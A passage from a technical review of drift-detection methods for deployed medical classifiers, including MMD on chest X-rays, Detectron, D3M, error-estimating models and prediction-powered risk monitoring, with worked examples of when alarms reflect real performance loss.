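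### A real change with a stable AUC

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used the arrival of COVID-19 to test drift detection on real images. They studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. They monitored a classifier for 14 findings by applying MMD to features from an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct images), to the classifier's outputs, or to both.

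The pandemic analysis compared samples of 500 images from different months. The combined detector raised a delayed alarm in the first wave, while the AUC averaged over the 14 findings stayed about the same. Radiologists could plainly see that the images had changed. Opacities in both lungs had become much more common, and fewer patients came in with other diseases.

The average AUC can stay stable while the model gets worse at detecting some findings, because improvements on other findings can cancel the decline. When Kore and colleagues simulated changes in the mix of hospital sites, the average performance scores changed by less than 3%, but the F1 scores for individual findings varied more. The labels also came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and the pandemic may have changed how radiologists wrote them.

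In the simulations, detection also depended strongly on sample size. The researchers replaced a growing share of the window with images of men. With 500 images on each side, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when they replaced half of the window. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once they had replaced 40%. If half the patients were men to begin with, the share of men had to reach 70% for the p-value to fall this low. Our hospital would need 80 days to collect 4,000 X-rays.

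The choice of features may be part of the problem, since Roschewitz and colleagues usually detected changes in patient sex with 250 images when they used SimCLR features. An autoencoder has to reproduce the whole image, and much of what it records is unrelated to sex.

Sensitivity also varied between groups of patients. The combined detector found an increase in patients aged 18 to 35 when these patients replaced 5% of the window, but needed 30% for patients over 65. Kore and colleagues could not explain such differences, but one reason may be how they measured the change. Young adults made up 6% of patients, so replacing 5% of the window raised their share by 4.7 percentage points. Patients over 65 made up 62%, so the same replacement would have raised their share by 1.9 points. This explains only part of the difference, because replacing 30% raised the older patients' share by about 11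 points, which is still more than the 4.7 points needed for young adults.

### Why an alarm can be useful without harm

Kore and colleagues argue that an alarm is useful as a prompt to re-evaluate the classifier. If diagnoses arrive late or are expensive to confirm, the hospital can put off labelling until the images have changed. If it already knows that performance has fallen, the drift may help explain why.

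An alarm can also show that the evaluation is out of date. In a simplified version of their example, 90% of a hospital's patients are men, and 8% of the classifier's alerts are wrong for men and 20% for women. If alerts are equally common in both groups, 9.2% of all alerts are wrong. The hospital checks this every month with a labelled sample of 90 men and 10 women. If 90% of the patients are later women, 18.8% of alerts will be wrong, but the monthly sample will still give 9.2%. With a drift alarm, the staff would know to change the sample.

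This argument holds only if the hospital has the resources to respond. If a feature test raises an alarm for nearly every visible change, as in the study by Badea and colleagues, the hospital could label many images and find nothing wrong. The cost calculation in the section on significance levels should therefore include alarms about harmless drift as well as false alarms. Lowering alpha does little to prevent alarms about harmless drift. When Badea and colleagues lowered it from 0.05 to 0.01, the feature test still raised an alarm in 90% of combinations.

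### Combining input drift with output confidence

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) shows that even the size of the drift can be misleading. Guan and Zhou tested PathGen-CLIP, an image-text network for pathology, on Camelyon17, a public collection of tissue images from five hospitals. Three hospitals used the same scanner and served as the reference. The other two each used a different scanner.

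The images from both of these hospitals had clearly drifted, with an MMD from the reference about 25 times as large as that of ordinary reference batches. Yet the AUC for recognizing tumours fell by about 0.25 at one hospital and rose slightly at the other, where the drift measured by Mahalanobis distance was twice as large as at the first.

Guan and Zhou therefore added a measure of the network's confidence, computed from the tumour probability p of each image:

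confidence index = 2 × average |p − 0.5|.

The confidence index is 0 if every probability is 0.5 and 1 if every probability is 0 or 1. It fell by 0.05–0.06 at the hospital where the AUC fell, and rose by 0.09–0.12 at the other. A version based on entropy gave the same result. Guan and Zhou suggest using input drift as an early warning and the index as a more direct sign of harm.

The evidence that the index tracks performance is thin. The 20 batches from each hospital share a scanner and staining, so the study in effect compares only two cases. A signal unrelated to performance would get the direction right in both by chance one time in four. Every batch also contained equal numbers of tumour and normal images, so changes in prevalence could not affect the index. As the section on uncertainty showed, a network can become more confident while all its answers are wrong.

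Output monitoring has more support from hospital records. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) monitored a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients in Toronto. They applied MMD to the model's outputs and found changes linked to the type of hospital, patients' age and the use of certain laboratory tests. When these changes occurred, the model performed worse for all patients or for some groups. For example, after changes in two blood tests, its AUC for patients with respiratory diseases was 0.12 lower.

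Even there, whether the model seemed to perform worse could depend on the measure. When Subasri and colleagues moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, its AUC for younger patients rose by 0.07, but the area under its precision-recall curve fell by 0.26. The second measure reflects the share of the model's alerts that are correct, and it can fall even if the model gets better at ranking patients by risk, for instance because deaths are rarer among the new patients.

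### Detectron: classifiers that try to disagree

Some tests are designed to detect harmful drift directly. Detectron, from *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022), tests whether the training images determine a classifier's answers on the new ones. Suppose that on the old scanner, pneumonia always shows up as both a shadow and a certain texture. A classifier could rely on either sign and give the same diagnoses. If the new scanner's noise reduction removes the texture, classifiers that rely on the shadow will start to disagree with those that rely on the texture.

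Detectron searches for such disagreements by training additional classifiers. For a window of 50 images, it works as follows.

1. The software trains a new classifier to give correct answers on the original training images but to contradict the deployed classifier on the 50 new ones. Each new image has a weight of 1/51, so contradicting all 50 counts for less than getting one more training image right.
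2. It sets aside the images on which the new classifier succeeded in disagreeing, and trains another classifier on the rest. It repeats this until it has up to five classifiers.
3. It records the share of the 50 images on which at least one of them disagreed.
4. It does the same with 100 random sets of 50 ordinary images that were not used for training. An alarm follows if the new images produced more disagreement than 95 of these 100 sets.

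The last step is necessary because a flexible network can learn to contradict the deployed classifier on almost any 50 images. The test therefore has to measure whether this is easier with the new images than with ordinary ones.

Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on CIFAR-10.1, with classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, and on tissue images from Camelyon17, with classifiers trained on images from other hospitals. They also tried a version that uses a KS test to compare the entropy of the classifiers' averaged predictions. The table shows the detection rates, together with those of D3M, a later method.

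| Detector | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | CIFAR-10.1, 50 images | Tissue, 10 images | Tissue, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBSD | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| D3M | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |

*Alpha is 0.05 for BBSD and Detectron and 0.10 for D3M.*

Detectron detected a new hospital with only ten images, but Ginsberg and colleagues chose changes that were known to reduce accuracy, so these results do not show whether it avoids raising an alarm when drift is harmless. Disagreement also does not prove that the deployed classifier is wrong. In the scanner example, the deployed classifier may be the one that relies on the shadow, in which case its diagnoses are as good as before.

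Detectron assumes that the relation between image and label has not changed. It can also fail if the network is so flexible that the training images hardly restrict its predictions on other images, because the new classifiers then disagree on ordinary images as easily as on shifted ones. It needs the original training images, which a hospital that buys its classifier may not have, and it may have to train 500 classifiers to set the threshold. The hospital can train these before the new scanner arrives, but would have to train them again for a different window size.

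### D3M: disagreement without retraining

D3M, the method presented in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, avoids this retraining. The classifier's last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each image instead of a single set of scores. D3M draws many sets of predictions from these ranges and finds the set that differs most from the classifier's average prediction. It raises an alarm if the two differ on a larger share of images than in nearly all samples of old images. D3M also doesn't need the training images once the classifier is in use.

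D3M comes close to Detectron in the published comparison, but the comparison favours D3M. The detection rates for the older methods match those that Ginsberg and colleagues reported at an alpha of 0.05, while D3M used 0.10. The comparison also leaves out the entropy version of Detectron. D3M's results varied widely between runs. On records of heart patients, its average detection rate was 38% with 10 patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50.

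Unlike the original Detectron study, the D3M study includes a test with harmless drift. The researchers trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 and monitored it on later ones, where its performance hardly fell. D3M raised few alarms, as intended. When they trained a model on younger adults and applied it to older patients, performance clearly fell, and D3M and the other methods detected the change. Both tests used patient records, so it is unclear whether D3M would also raise few alarms after a harmless change of scanner.

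D3M's idealized form can provably tell harmful from harmless drift under certain conditions, including an unchanged relation between input and label. It can also provably fail if the deployed classifier is poor. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of the old images can disagree on up to 20% of them. If such classifiers can disagree on at most 15% of the new images, the new images look less suspicious than the old ones, and the detection rate stays near alpha however many images the hospital collects.

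D3M also depends on a temperature setting that controls how varied the predictions are. If this setting is poorly chosen, D3M can raise an alarm on every window, whether or not the data has drifted. The hospital would have to check the setting on practice windows.

### Estimating errors without labels

Another approach is to train a second model to predict where the first one makes mistakes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can be easier than the original task, because the second model only has to recognize the kinds of cases that the first tends to get wrong. It doesn't have to predict the size of the errors accurately, as long as it usually ranks large errors above small ones.

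1. The second model learns from labelled data to estimate the first model's error on each case.
2. On other labelled data, the software chooses one threshold for the true error and one for the estimated error. It looks for a pair where the estimate finds as many high-error cases as possible, while at most 20% of the cases it flags are wrongly flagged.
3. During use, it tracks the share of all cases so far whose estimated error is above the threshold.
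4. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on this share exceeds an upper bound on the share of high-error cases in the old data, plus a tolerance.

The bounds remain valid however often the software checks them. To test the first two steps, Amoukou and colleagues used four non-image datasets, such as house prices and bicycle rentals. They removed most examples of certain groups from the training data and later brought them back. The second models were weak, explaining less than 30% of the variation in error, but they still found 40% to 90% of the high-error cases. On the changed data, usually no more than 25% of the flags were wrong, though this rose to 40% in some tests.

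The guarantee against false alarms assumes that wrongly flagged cases do not become more common. Suppose 100 of 1,000 old X-rays have high errors, and the second model flags 80 of them and 20 others. A new scanner then adds harmless noise that causes the second model to flag more X-rays wrongly. Out of 1,000 new X-rays, it flags 80 with high errors and 80 others. The flagged share rises from 10% to 16%, and the hospital may get an alarm although the classifier is no worse. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of the assumption in their data, but the hospital could not check this in its own data without labels.

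The method can also be slow to respond after a long quiet period, because it averages over all cases since monitoring began. If the share of high-error X-rays is 10% for a year and then doubles for a month, the average rises only to 10.8%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, there should be no alarm yet, even if the second model makes no mistakes.

Badea and colleagues tested the error estimator on chest X-rays, without the continuous monitoring. Their second models explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error. The flagged share did not help predict the Brier score, but it reduced the prediction error for AUC by 30% and for F1 by 20%. They do not consider this a fair test of the method because their second models were so weak.

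### Adding a few labels

A small number of labels can replace the assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine them with labels from a second model. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 new X-rays without diagnoses, and radiologists label another 100 chosen at random. Judged by the second model's labels, the classifier is wrong on 6% of the 1,000. On the other 100, it is wrong on 7% according to the second model but on 11% according to the radiologists. The estimated error rate is

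6% + (11% − 7%) = 10%.

The difference in brackets corrects the second model's bias, so the estimate is right on average and the limit on false alarms holds even if that model is poor. If the second model usually agrees with the radiologists, the estimate is also more precise than one from the 100 labels alone. The hospital can't use the classifier's predicted classes as the second set of labels, because the classifier would never appear to be wrong and the formula would reduce to the radiologists' 11%. Zhang and colleagues also track the average error since monitoring began, so their method can be slow to react after a quiet period too.

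After an alarm, simply labelling a random sample of new images can reveal a large decline. If the classifier used to be wrong on 10% of X-rays, the hospital could label 100 randomly chosen new ones and conclude that the classifier has become worse if it gets at least 16 wrong. The probability of at least 16 errors is 4% if the error rate is still 10%, and 87% if it has doubled to 20%.

A random sample is much less informative about missed cases. If 2% of patients have pneumonia, 100 X-rays contain about two cases, too few to show whether the classifier now misses more of them. To find 50 cases, radiologists would have to label about 2,500 X-rays. They can reduce this work by labelling a larger share of the X-rays with high pneumonia scores and giving each of those less weight in the estimate. But they must also label some with low scores, because the missed cases are among them.
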